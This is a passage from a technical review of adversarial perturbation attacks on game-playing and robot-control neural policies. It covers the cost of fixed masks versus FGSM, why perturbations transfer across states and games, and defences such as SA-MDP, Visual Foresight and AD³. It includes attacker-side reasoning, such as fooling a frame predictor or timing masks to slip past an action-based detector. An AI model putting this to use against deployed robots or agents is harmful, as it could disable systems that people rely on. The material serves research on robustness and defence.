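FGSM needs no preparation, so a mask saves computation only if the attacker uses it for long enough. Against the DQN agent in Pong, preparing UAP-S takes 36.4 seconds, and each decision then costs 0.027 ms instead of 1.3 ms. The number of decisions needed to recover the preparation time is

$$n=\frac{36.4}{0.0013-0.000027}\approx 28{,}600$$

The agent acts once every four frames, or 15 times a second, so the break-even point comes after about 32 minutes of play. The preparation time had a standard deviation of 21.1 seconds. If preparation were one standard deviation shorter or longer, the break-even point would come after about 13 or 50 minutes.

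The same calculation for the other attacks and agents gives these playing times:

| Victim in Pong | OSFW(U) | UAP-S | UAP-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 5 minutes | 32 minutes | 121 minutes |
| PPO | 4 minutes | 22 minutes | 74 minutes |
| A2C | 4 minutes | 6 minutes | 30 minutes |

UAP-O takes longest to pay off, probably because its DeepFool steps are weaker, and OSFW(U) pays off soonest because it never corrects its mask.

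These figures measure computing time, not time lost in the game. FGSM runs between frames, while the victim is waiting anyway, and 36 seconds of graphics card time is very little. For a single game of Pong, FGSM takes less total computation than the mask. Over several hours the mask takes less, but few attackers would notice the difference. The saving matters more when many copies of the same agent run at once. With 100 copies, the UAP-S mask would make up for its preparation time after 19 seconds of play.

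### Costs that the timings leave out

The attacker must first obtain the victim's weights, as with FGSM, and this may be much harder than meeting any deadline. Tekgul and Marchal leave the black-box case to future work. They plan to extract a model of the victim and then search for masks that transfer from it, which would increase every figure above.

Unlike FGSM, their masks also require a recorded episode in the form the network receives, which takes as long to capture as the episode lasts. Someone with the weights and a copy of the game can make the recording privately. To attack a robot in a hospital or factory, they may have to tap its camera feed well beforehand. The fixed mask in *CIVA* also requires a recording.

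The attacker also has to search for a separate mask for each victim, even for the three Pong agents, which share a game and a network design. If the operator retrains an agent, the attacker may have to obtain the new weights and repeat the search. FGSM also needs the new weights, but the attacker can then use it immediately.

The preparation times also exclude trial and error. An attacker has to choose the budget, the number of passes through the recording and the fooling rate at which to stop, and then test whether the mask lowers the return by playing some episodes with it. The uneven results of UAP-O against the single-frame Pong agent show why this test is necessary.

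### How the comparison changes with larger policies

The Atari networks are small by current standards. Many recent robot policies are larger vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. VLAs mostly learn from recorded demonstrations instead of rewards, but an attacker who wants a new perturbation still has to compute a gradient through the network.

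Xie, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TurboVLA*, measured how long several of these models take to produce their next actions on one RTX 4090 graphics card. Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026), in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, found that over a whole episode FGSM took about 2.5 times as long as normal operation, and PGD with ten steps about ten times as long. Multiplying a model's normal time by these ratios gives a rough estimate of the time an attacker would need for each new perturbation.

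| Policy | Parameters | Measured inference | Estimated FGSM | Estimated PGD, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 7.5 billion | 203 ms | 0.5 s | 2.0 s |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7.7 billion | 112 ms | 0.3 s | 1.1 s |
| π0.5 | 3.4 billion | 239 ms | 0.6 s | 2.4 s |
| SmolVLA | 0.5 billion | 213 ms | 0.5 s | 2.1 s |
| TurboVLA | 0.2 billion | 31 ms | 0.08 s | 0.3 s |

The estimates could be off by a factor of two or more. Trinh and colleagues used a different graphics card and three different models, of which only OpenVLA-OFT appears in the table. They also write in their main text that PGD on OpenVLA-OFT takes about ten times as long as FGSM, not ten times as long as normal inference, which would make it 2.8 seconds. Still, FGSM takes hundreds of milliseconds on most of these policies, compared with one or two on the Atari agents. The number of parameters is only a rough guide to speed, since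 SmolVLA is slower than a model 15 times its size.

A slower attack does not always miss the deadline, because large policies often plan several movements at once. According to *VLALagBench* (2026), the model usually predicts a chunk of actions, and the robot executes some of them before switching to a new chunk. In one of its examples, the robot executes five actions out of ten. If each action lasts 50 ms, the interval used in *Same Path, Less Time* (2026), the robot needs a new chunk every 250 ms. The same paper reports 150 ms for one inference of π0.5, which leaves the attacker 100 ms, but FGSM would take about 375 ms, which is too long.

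With longer chunks, the attacker has enough time for FGSM again. *From Pixels to Actions* (2026) describes a policy that takes 282.5 ms on an RTX 3090 to produce 30 actions, all of which the robot carries out. At 50 ms per action, the attacker would have about 1.2 seconds, which is enough for FGSM (roughly 0.7 seconds) but not for PGD with ten steps (about 2.8 seconds). Some robots keep moving on their old chunk while the model computes the next, so an attack that takes too long delays the new actions instead of stopping the robot.

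FGSM may be too weak for some of these models even when there is time to run it. Trinh and colleagues tested FGSM and PGD with a budget of 8/255, or about 0.03. OpenVLA-OFT completed 96.5% of its simulated tasks without an attack, 83.5% under FGSM and 18.2% under PGD. For DeepThinkVLA, the figures were 93.0%, 55.8% and 49.8%. On a policy like OpenVLA-OFT, the attacker has to choose between a weak one-step attack and an iterative one that takes over a second for each observation.

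An attacker can shorten the computation by leaving out most of the network. *ADVLA* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) computed gradients only through OpenVLA's image encoder, which took about 0.06 seconds per step on an H100, a data-centre graphics card. With a budget of 4/255 and four steps per frame, the failure rate rose from 23.5% to 90.7%, and with five or six steps it was close to 100%. Six steps take about 0.36 seconds, which is still longer than OpenVLA's own inference took on the consumer card that Xie and colleagues used.

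Preparation also takes longer. Zhang and colleagues report that an earlier method, UADA, needs about 15 hours on an H100 to produce one reusable patch, which also raised the failure rate to 100%. They compare this with 0.06 seconds for one step of their own attack, ADVLA, and claim a speed-up of several orders of magnitude. But the 15 hours are needed only once, while ADVLA takes 0.36 seconds at every frame, so the patch takes less computing time in total after about 150,000 frames, or a little over eight hours of control at five decisions a second. The patch is plainly visible, while the ADVLA changes are small. For an attacker with a deadline, the total matters less than when the computing must be done, and all 15 hours can come before the robot is switched on.

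## 2021–2022: why a direction found in one state can work in others

A mask prepared in advance is useful only if it also works on states the attacker never recorded, and in most of the Atari experiments it did. Working through a simple policy by hand shows part of the reason, along with a limit of masks that per-step attacks do not have.

### A policy with two actions

Suppose a policy can only move a paddle up or down, and that its preference for moving up is

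$$p(s)=w\cdot s+b$$

Here w holds one weight for each input value and b is a constant. The paddle moves up when p(s) is positive and down when it is negative. Adding a perturbation r changes the preference by w·r, whatever the state. By the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, the largest possible shift with a budget of ε per input value is

$$\max_{\|r\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}|w\cdot r|=\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$$

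With 28,224 inputs, an average |w| of 0.01 and ε = 0.01, the shift is 2.8. An attacker who alters only the newest of the four frames controls 7,056 inputs and gets a shift of 0.7.

If the preference is 2 in one state and −2 in another, a mask that lowers it by 2.8 changes these values to −0.8 and −4.8. The paddle then moves down in both states, so the mask changes the action only in the first. A per-step attack can add the mask in the first state and subtract it in the second, which changes both actions. If the agent moves up in half of the recorded states, a fixed mask can fool it in at most 50% of them, while a per-step attack can reach 100%.

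The limit matters less during play than on a recording. A paddle that always moves down soon sits at the bottom of the screen, where the undisturbed policy would move up for almost every ball, so the mask changes the action in most of the states that occur during play.

Korkmaz (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, proves a similar result for linear policies with any number of actions. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal model of an environment, here a game.) Each action a has its own weight vector w_a, and the agent takes the action with the largest score w_a·s. The proof considers a set of states that supply much of the reward, and an action b that earns nothing in many of them. It assumes that the best action leads every other by less than d, and that the overlap between two weight vectors is less than a fraction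 α of the squared length of either. The attacker then adds

$$r=\frac{2d}{(1-\alpha)\,\|w_b\|^2}\,w_b$$

This raises the score of b by 2d/(1 − α) and the score of any other action by less than α times as much. Action b therefore gains more than 2d on every other action. No other action led b by more than d, so the agent takes b in all of these states. When there are many inputs, a random vector of the same length is nearly perpendicular to every weight vector, so it hardly changes the scores.

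Near any one state, a deep network behaves roughly like a linear policy, but unlike in this example, the weights differ from state to state. The same mask can push the paddle down in one state and up in another, so it could fool the agent in more than half of the states. It can also lose its effect where the weights have changed too much.

A direction found in one state can work in others even if the states' most sensitive directions overlap only slightly. Two random directions in a space of 28,224 inputs typically have a cosine of about 1/√28,224, or 0.006. A mask whose cosine with a state's most sensitive direction is 0.1 has a tenth of the effect of the best perturbation of the same length, but about 17 times the effect of random noise.

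### One state's perturbation in other episodes and games

Korkmaz tested how far this overlap extends in trained agents. She computed a perturbation from a single state and added it to other states, whereas OSFW averages gradients over many frames. She calls a direction v highly sensitive if a small perturbation along v greatly reduces the expected return while a random perturbation of the same size does not. She defines sensitivity by return because a changed action is not always a worse one.

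The agents played six Atari games and learned with double DQN, a refinement of DQN. Korkmaz compared these settings:

- **Individual states.** The attacker computes a new perturbation for every state. This is the baseline.
- **Another episode.** The attacker computes a perturbation for one random state and adds it to every state of a different episode.
- **Another game.** The random state and the policy used to compute the perturbation come from a different game.
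- **Another algorithm.** The attacker adds the perturbation to an agent trained with a different algorithm, on the same game or on another.

She computed the perturbations with Carlini and Wagner's optimizer and with an elastic-net version of it. The elastic-net version also penalizes the sum of the absolute changes, so it concentrates the perturbation on fewer pixels. She scaled every perturbation to the same Euclidean length κ, chosen so that Gaussian noise of that length had little effect on the return. The measure of damage is

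$$\text{Impact}=\frac{\text{Score}_{\max}-\text{Score}_{\text{set}}}{\text{Score}_{\max}-\text{Score}_{\min}}$$

where Score_max is the agent's score without an attack, Score_set its score in the setting under test, and Score_min its score when it takes the worst action in every state. An impact of 0 means no damage. For a Pong agent that scores 21 undisturbed and −21 at worst, an impact of 0.95 is a score of about −19. The table gives averages over ten episodes.

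| Perturbation | BankHeist | RoadRunner | JamesBond | CrazyClimber | TimePilot | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic-net, new for every state | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Elastic-net, one state of another episode | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Elastic-net, one state of another game | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Carlini–Wagner, new for every state | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
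| Carlini–Wagner, one state of another episode | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| Carlini–Wagner, one state of another game | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

With the elastic-net method, a single perturbation computed in one state of another episode did at least as much damage as perturbations computed separately for each state, in every game except TimePilot. With the Carlini–Wagner method, the reused perturbation matched the per-state attack only in CrazyClimber and Pong, and in BankHeist the impact fell from 0.69 to 0.12. Whether a direction works in other states therefore depends heavily on how the attacker finds it, even when the victim and the length of the perturbation stay the same.

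Most surprisingly, an elastic-net perturbation from a different game had an impact of at least 0.31 in every game, and in JamesBond it did more damage than one from JamesBond itself. The Carlini–Wagner perturbations transferred well to RoadRunner and Pong, weakly to JamesBond, and not at all to the other three games.

To test transfer across algorithms, Korkmaz used agents trained with SA-DDQN, which penalizes a policy during training if a small change to a state could make it rank another action above the chosen one. Perturbations from an ordinary agent playing the same game had an impact of 0.40 in RoadRunner, 0.76 in BankHeist and 1.00 in Pong. Those from an ordinary agent playing another game had impacts of 0.55, 0.24 and 0.66. Gaussian noise had an impact of at most 0.06. The experiment shows that the sensitivity carries over to SA-DDQN agents, but it does not show that SA-DDQN's guarantee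 fails, because the guarantee covers changes of up to 1/255 per pixel and the limit on the perturbations' Euclidean length does not keep each pixel within that range.

### Why one push can do more harm than many

In JamesBond, elastic-net perturbations computed separately for each state hardly hurt the agent, with an impact of 0.10, but reusing a single perturbation across states had an impact of 0.61. Korkmaz traced the difference to the agent's actions. The separate perturbations caused a different wrong action in each state, while the reused one kept pushing the agent towards action 12. The player has to jump over obstacles, and repeating action 12 keeps the jumps too short. In CrazyClimber, the reused perturbation left the agent stuck in a position from which almost any other action would have freed it. The linear policy behaves the same way, and these results support the same explanation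 for the single-frame Freeway agent, which fixed masks hurt more than FGSM did.

Korkmaz also measured how concentrated the changes were. Among the actions that the perturbation changed, 71% switched to the most favoured action in CrazyClimber, 38% in BankHeist, 35% in JamesBond and 19% in TimePilot. In RoadRunner, 28% switched to the two actions that move the player directly left, compared with about 12% if the changes had been spread evenly across the game's 18 actions. The perturbation did favour certain actions, but in the other four games most of the changed actions went elsewhere, unlike in CrazyClimber. Korkmaz's statement that the perturbation in JamesBond shifts "all actions towards action 12" is too strong for a share of 35%.

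The perturbation also changed which states the agent reached. At each step of the attacked episodes, Korkmaz recorded the action that the policy would have taken without the perturbation. The mix of these actions resembled that of normal play in RoadRunner, JamesBond and TimePilot. It was very different in Pong, BankHeist and CrazyClimber, so the attacked agent was spending its time in states it rarely reached otherwise. The direction was still harmful in those states, although it was computed from a state in normal play.

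### What shared directions do and do not prove

The experiments show that, in these agents, a direction computed in one state can ruin the return when applied in many others, while random noise of the same length cannot. Korkmaz argues more broadly that the directions correspond to non-robust features, which are patterns that help a network choose well but can be altered by a tiny change. She attributes these features to the training environments rather than to particular agents.

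The Gaussian-noise control is too weak to settle this. Gaussian noise spreads its change over all the pixels, while an elastic-net perturbation concentrates it on relatively few. Some of the damage could come from strongly changing a few pixels, wherever they are. That would fit with elastic-net perturbations transferring better between games. Korkmaz could have tested this by shuffling the same pixel changes to random positions.

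It is also unclear whether transfer between games comes from the environments or the agents. If a direction from CrazyClimber harms an agent playing Pong, the cause is something the two agents share. That could be a property of Atari screens, the type of network, the way the frames are prepared or the family of training algorithms. Korkmaz did vary the agent's design in Pong, applying a perturbation from one version of double DQN to four versions. The impact was 1.00 on all four when the perturbation came from Pong and at least 0.97 when it came from another game. But two of the differences between these versions are small. One changes which stored experiences the agent trains on, and the other changes only the last layers of the network. A better test would use a network that processes the screen differently, such as a transformer.

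Korkmaz measured lost return, and a modest overlap between the most sensitive directions of different states can be enough to lose a game. A high impact therefore doesn't mean that these directions are nearly parallel.

### Boundaries that line up

*A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) covers the explanation based on non-robust features and an older one based on the shape of decision boundaries. A decision boundary is the surface between inputs that a classifier labels differently. In a 2016 study, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest perturbation that changes CaffeNet's label for each of many photographs. Each perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle, so its direction shows the boundary's orientation near that photograph.

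For a linear classifier with two labels, all these perturbations lie along one line. To see how close CaffeNet comes to this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues scaled the perturbations to the same length, stacked them into a matrix and computed its singular values, which measure how much of the collection lies along each of a series of perpendicular directions. The values fell quickly compared with those of random vectors, so most of the perturbations lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image.

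They then drew a random vector from the space spanned by the 100 strongest directions and added it to photographs not used to calculate them. It changed nearly 38% of the labels, compared with 10% for random patterns and 85% for the universal pattern. The subspace accounts for part of the effect, and the search for a good direction inside it accounts for much of the rest.

A perturbation computed for one random photograph and scaled to the same length did much worse than the universal pattern. Korkmaz, however, found that a perturbation computed from one Atari state often works in other states. One likely reason for the difference is that the frames of a game resemble one another far more than photographs do.

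Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, turned the idea into a theorem about flat boundaries. Suppose that every input lies one unit from its nearest boundary, and that the smallest perturbations all lie in a subspace of m dimensions. Then there is a vector v with

$$\|v\|_2\le\frac{\sqrt{e\,m}}{\delta}$$

such that either adding v or subtracting it changes the label for all but a share δ of the inputs (e is about 2.718). For a linear classifier with L labels, m is L − 1. A linear policy with 18 actions therefore has a vector at most 14 units long that works, with one sign or the other, on at least half of its states. Random noise would need a length of the order of √28,224, or 168 units.

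A fixed mask has only one sign, so it can't switch between adding and subtracting a direction, and it meets the same limit as with the two-action policy. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that a single vector can fool a linear classifier with two balanced labels on only half of the inputs, although a single direction, added to some inputs and subtracted from others, fools it on all of them.

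Deep networks are more vulnerable than this theorem predicts. Their smallest perturbations spread over more dimensions than there are labels, so the flat model guarantees only a fairly large universal perturbation. The real ones are small and work without changing sign between inputs. The 2017 explanation is that the decision boundary is curved. If the boundary bends around an input, a short sideways step either way crosses it. When the boundary bends in the same directions around most inputs, a single vector can fool the network on nearly all of them.

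They tested this on LeNet, a small network trained to classify small photographs into ten categories. Using 100 images, they found the directions in which its boundaries bend most. Random vectors drawn from these directions fooled the network on nearly 85% of new images. The 2016 algorithm needed at least 2,000 images to reach about the same rate. Random vectors from the subspace of smallest perturbations fooled the network less often.

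### Measuring the shared direction in policies

Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied a related measurement to Atari agents. For each state s_i in a set S, she computed the gradient g_i that FGSM would use, and then looked for the single direction that agrees best with all of them:

$$\mathcal{G}_S=\arg\max_{\|z\|_2=1}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(z\cdot g_i)^2$$

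She collected states over ten episodes and repeated this in a separate run. To compare the two resulting directions, she divided the average of (z·g)² for the direction from the other run by the same average for the run's own best direction. A value of 1 means the other run's direction is just as good. She also disturbed the frames in the other run.

| Source of the direction | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner | Pong |
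|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed run | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Brightness and contrast changed | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Compression artifacts | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Blurred frames | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Rotated frames | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The main direction is nearly identical between runs in Freeway and fairly stable in BankHeist and RoadRunner. The Pong value of 0.49 is a ratio of squared slopes, so the slope along the other run's direction is typically about 70% of the slope along the best one.

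The lower rows suggest that reusing a direction may have limits. A direction that Korkmaz computed from blurred frames is only weakly related to the same agent's sensitivity on clean frames. An attacker who records a robot's camera under one lens or lighting and attacks under another might face the same problem. The drop under the Carlini–Wagner attack suggests that recordings of undisturbed play may have a similar limitation.

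The quotient doesn't predict how well a fixed mask works. BankHeist, RoadRunner and Pong appear in both of Korkmaz's studies, and ranking them by quotient gives the reverse of ranking them by the impact of a reused elastic-net perturbation. One reason may be that squaring removes the sign. In the two-action linear policy, every gradient lies along w, so the quotient is 1, yet a fixed mask fools the agent on only half of a balanced set of states. The quotient also doesn't measure how much of the total sensitivity lies along the main direction. For DreamerV3, an agent with memory, *CIVA* reports that 32 directions account for over 95% of the energy of 600 separately computed perturbations.

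The 2024 study also revises Korkmaz's 2021 conclusion that SA-DDQN agents share "the exact same" sensitive directions with ordinary ones. Its pictures show that the main direction for SA-DDQN agents is concentrated on different pixels. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021) had already found that the smallest perturbations for these agents vary more smoothly across the screen, and that their training removes some sensitivities while creating others. The findings are compatible if a perturbation from an ordinary agent can harm an SA-DDQN agent without following its most sensitive direction. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) reports a stronger effect in image classifiers, where perturbations for different inputs have no shared direction after adversarial training.

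Even ordinary agents that play the same game differ in some of their sensitive directions. *FLARE* (2023) uses this to identify stolen copies of an agent. It computes universal masks from randomly chosen states and keeps those that fool the original agent in any state but do not transfer to independently trained agents with the same network design.

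## 2020–2026: defences tested against fixed masks

The obvious defence is to train on attacked inputs. This helped image classifiers only a little against universal perturbations, and it has done worse on agents. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, 2020) trained a DQN agent on Pong while attacking half of the frames. The agent scored 10.1 without an attack, compared with 21 for an ordinary agent, and still lost every point under a PGD attack.

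Tekgul and Marchal tested two existing defences against fixed masks, SA-MDP and Visual Foresight, and added their own, AD³. SA-MDP, from Zhang and colleagues, changes how the agent learns. Visual Foresight replaces suspicious frames while the agent runs, and AD³ looks for unusual sequences of actions. Almost all the evidence on fixed masks comes from their paper, and the scores of defended agents cover only DQN agents playing Pong and Freeway.

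### SA-MDP: penalizing changes of action

Zhang and colleagues describe an attack on observations as a function ν that replaces the true state s with another state ν(s) from a permitted set B(s). The agent acts on ν(s), but the environment continues from s. They call this a state-adversarial Markov decision process, or SA-MDP, and the name is also used for agents trained with their method. A fixed mask is the simple case ν(s) = s + r, with the same r in every state.

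They prove a limit on what the strongest attack ν* can cost a policy π:

$$\max_s\big[V_\pi(s)-\tilde V_{\pi\circ\nu^*}(s)\big]\ \le\ \alpha\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big),\qquad \alpha=2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\max|R|$$

The left side is the largest drop in expected discounted return. D_TV is the total variation distance between the action probabilities with and without the perturbation. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is about 19,800, but the discounted return cannot exceed 100, so the bound gives no information unless the distance stays below about 0.005. The bound is mainly useful for showing that training should keep this distance small.

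A DQN agent always takes its top-ranked action, so the distance is 0 if the action stays the same and 1 if it changes. Zhang and colleagues add this penalty to the training loss:

$$\sum_s \max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \max_{a\neq a^*(s)} Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*(s)),\ -c\Big\}$$

Here a*(s) is the action the agent chooses in the clean state s. The inner part finds the permitted perturbation that most raises another action's value relative to that of a*(s). Training reduces this gap until a*(s) leads by at least c even in the worst case, after which the penalty has no further effect at that state. Since B(s) contains s + r for every mask r within the budget, the penalty covers all such masks without computing any of them.

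The worst perturbation is hard to find exactly. One version of the method searches for it with PGD. The other uses convex relaxation, which replaces the network's non-linear units with simpler bounds to get an upper limit on the worst case. It can also certify an action, proving that no perturbation within the budget changes it.

Zhang and colleagues trained the agents with a budget of 1/255, or about 0.004. In Pong and Freeway, convex relaxation certified every action during the test games, so no mask of that size can change an action or the score in those games. This is a stronger result than any experiment with masks, and it applies at about the budget where UAP-S began to halve the scores of undefended agents. In BankHeist, 98.4% of the actions were certified. Only 47.5% were certified in RoadRunner, although 50-step PGD did not lower the score there.

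The robust Freeway agent scored lower than the ordinary agent without an attack, at 30 compared with 34. The version trained with PGD scored 33.9 without an attack, but it had no certified actions and its score fell to 23.7 under attack.

### How the defended agents scored

Tekgul and Marchal downloaded the SA-MDP agents for Pong and Freeway and attacked them with perturbation budgets well above the one used in training. They also built Visual Foresight, described below, for their own DQN agents. The tables give average returns over ten games.

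| Pong | ε | No attack | FGSM | OSFW | UAP-S | UAP-O | OSFW(U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.01 | 21.0 | −21.0 | −20.0 | −21.0 | −19.8 | −21.0 |
| SA-MDP | 0.01 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| SA-MDP | 0.02 | 21.0 | −14.6 | −20.5 | −20.6 | −20.6 | −21.0 |
| SA-MDP | 0.05 | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −20.6 | −20.6 | −21.0 |
| Visual Foresight | 0.01 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −19.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −21.0 |
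| Visual Foresight | 0.02 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −19.7 | 9.4 | 5.3 | −20.5 |
| Visual Foresight | 0.05 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −20.0 | 7.6 | −14.1 | −21.0 |

| Freeway | ε | No attack | FGSM | OSFW | UAP-S | UAP-O | OSFW(U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.01 | 34.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| SA-MDP | 0.01 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| SA-MDP | 0.02 | 30.0 | 29.8 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 29.4 | 30.0 |
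| SA-MDP | 0.05 | 30.0 | 21.1 | 20.9 | 21.1 | 21.1 | 21.1 |
| Visual Foresight | 0.01 | 32.0 | 32.6 | 24.1 | 22.9 | 25.8 | 20.9 |
| Visual Foresight | 0.02 | 32.0 | 32.6 | 1.1 | 24.0 | 25.6 | 4.4 |
| Visual Foresight | 0.05 | 32.0 | 32.6 | 1.0 | 29.0 | 23.9 | 0.0 |

The SA-MDP agents receive one frame at a time, so UAP-S and UAP-O are the same attack on them. In Pong, the agent keeps a perfect score at ε = 0.01, about two and a half times its training budget, but collapses at 0.02. There, its mean score under FGSM is −14.6 (standard deviation 8.8) and it avoids defeat in one game out of ten, while under the fixed masks it loses all ten.

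Tekgul and Marchal's undefended Pong agent scores between −20.0 and −21.0 under the reused patterns at ε = 0.02. The SA-MDP agent scores about the same, so its robust training no longer protects it at that budget.

Training with a larger budget might seem the natural remedy, but Tekgul and Marchal report that it led to poor performance.

In Freeway, the SA-MDP agent loses almost no score at 0.02 and still scores about 21 points at 0.05. Its score is nearly the same under all five attacks, which suggests that it falls back on one simple behaviour, such as walking up the screen regardless of the traffic. That can score points in Freeway, whereas in Pong a player loses a point for every missed ball.

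### Visual Foresight: checking a frame against a prediction

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, used the fact that an agent's recent past largely determines what it should see next. Several of them had also designed the strategically timed attack. Their defence works as follows:

1. A second network predicts the current frame from the last few frames and the actions the agent took.
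2. The policy computes its action probabilities twice, once with the frame it received and once with the predicted frame.
3. If the two sets of probabilities differ by more than a threshold, the defence treats the received frame as attacked.
4. The agent then acts on the predicted frame.

The last step lets the agent keep playing, whereas a detector for images can only reject the input. The defence also needs no examples of attacks. Lin and colleagues trained the predictor on a million frames of each game, recorded while the agent chose a random action 30% of the time. They tested it on five Atari games against FGSM and two slower per-step attacks with a budget of 0.003. The agents kept good scores even when the attacker altered a large share of the frames. Detection depended heavily on the predictor's accuracy.

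During a continuous attack, the older frames that the predictor uses are also perturbed. Lin and colleagues assumed that these perturbations do little harm, because the attacker designed them to fool the policy, not the predictor. They noted that an attacker who knew about the defence could start several steps early to mislead the predictor, but argued that the extra steps would make the attack easier to spot. A fixed mask needs no such planning, because it is in every frame from the start.

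Tekgul and Marchal's version of Visual Foresight uses three observations to predict every fourth. It restores a perfect Pong score against FGSM at all three budgets. Against UAP-S at ε = 0.01, however, the agent scores 0.7, and against OSFW(U) it loses every point. FGSM is the strongest attack on most undefended agents, but an attacker who expects Visual Foresight would do better with a fixed mask.

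One likely reason is that the predictor copies the mask. It has learned to reproduce the unchanging parts of the screen, and a pattern that appears in all three earlier frames looks like part of the background. The predicted frame would also contain the mask, the two sets of probabilities would agree, and the defence would raise no alarm. Copying cannot be the whole explanation, because UAP-O, the only one of these masks that is identical in all four frames, does less damage than OSFW(U), whose four patterns differ. OSFW(U) also changes nearly every pixel by the full budget, which may disrupt the predictor. Tekgul and Marchal report only scores and lost games for this defence, so their results don't show how much each effect contributes.

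Against UAP-S, the Freeway agent with Visual Foresight scores 22.9 at ε = 0.01 and 29.0 at ε = 0.05, so the larger mask does less harm. The larger mask probably changes the action probabilities more, so the change crosses the detection threshold more often.

Visual Foresight's results are weaker than the paper's text suggests. The paper calls the defence effective against FGSM and UAP-S because it "can recover" the victim's average return, but in Pong the return rose from −21 to only 0.7, 9.4 or 7.6, depending on the budget, out of a possible 21. The claim fits the share of games lost better, which fell from 100% to zero under UAP-S at budgets of 0.01 and 0.02. The two measures do not quite agree, because an agent that wins every game finishes each one at least a point ahead and so cannot average 0.7. Either some games stopped before one side reached 21 points, or the figures come from different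 runs.

At the smallest budget, the Freeway scores are better than the Pong scores, between 20.9 and 25.8 for the reused patterns. At budgets of 0.02 and above, OSFW and OSFW(U) again remove nearly all of the score. Without an attack, the defence lowers the score from 34 to 32, probably because of false alarms.

### AD³: watching the actions

Tekgul and Marchal's own defence, the Action Distribution Divergence Detector (AD³), ignores the screen and looks only at the agent's actions. A trained agent tends to follow a given action with the same few others in every episode, and an attack disturbs this habit. AD³ estimates the probability that action a′ comes directly after action a by counting:

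$$P(a'\mid a)=\frac{N(a,a')}{N(a)}$$

where N(a, a′) is the number of times a′ followed a, and N(a) the number of times a occurred with a successor. It then works in three stages. The agent first plays 12 episodes in a safe environment, from which AD³ learns the normal probabilities. It plays 24 more, and AD³ measures how far the probabilities in each episode stray from the normal ones, using the KL divergence. The threshold is a high percentile of these values, or their maximum. In use, AD³ updates the probabilities at every step and raises an alarm if the divergence stays above the threshold for most of a short window.

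Making a mask fainter does not help the attacker evade such a detector as long as the mask still changes the agent's actions. A mask that pushes the agent towards one action should be especially easy to detect, since the agent will keep repeating that action.

At ε = 0.01, AD³ had perfect precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of attacked episodes that set off an alarm) against all five attacks on all three Pong agents. In Freeway, both were perfect in 12 of 15 combinations of agent and attack. The exceptions were FGSM against the DQN agent, with a recall of 0.8, and OSFW and OSFW(U) against the PPO agent, with recalls of 0.5 and 0.6. Some attacks in Freeway changed only 20% to 30% of the actions in an episode, too few for AD³ to detect. The PPO agent's score stayed high under OSFW(U), so the attacks AD³ missed there did limited harm.

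Detection was harder in Breakout because attacked games can end after as few as 112 steps. The estimated probabilities look abnormal in every game until they settle. AD³ ignores the first 400 steps in Pong but can skip only 60 in Breakout, so it raises false alarms. For the Breakout DQN agent, it caught every game attacked with UAP-S or UAP-O, but its precision was 0.7. For OSFW(U), precision and recall were both 0.2.

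Tekgul and Marchal tuned the detector separately for each game and agent and reported its scores with the best settings. These scores are probably optimistic, because a defender who has never seen the attack could not tune the detector so closely.

AD³ does not help the agent play, so Tekgul and Marchal propose that the agent suspend the game after an alarm, and they count a suspended game as not lost. By this measure, the Pong agent with AD³ lost no games under any attack at ε = 0.01 or 0.02, while the SA-MDP agent lost at least nine in ten at 0.02. The comparison favours AD³ because stopping has no penalty in Pong. Stopping does have a downside for a robot in the middle of a task, and an attacker who only wants to stop the robot could set off the alarm on purpose.

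An attacker who knows about AD³ can add the mask less often, though Tekgul and Marchal point out that this weakens the attack. The loss may be small if the attacker chooses the moments well, since the strategically timed attack did full damage while perturbing a quarter of the steps. That attack used a fresh perturbation each time, and nobody seems to have tried the same timing with a stored mask. A mask that changed a quarter of the actions would fall in the range where AD³ already missed some attacks in Freeway. But to time the mask, the attacker would have to read each frame and run the victim's network, which loses much of the simplicity of using a fixed mask.

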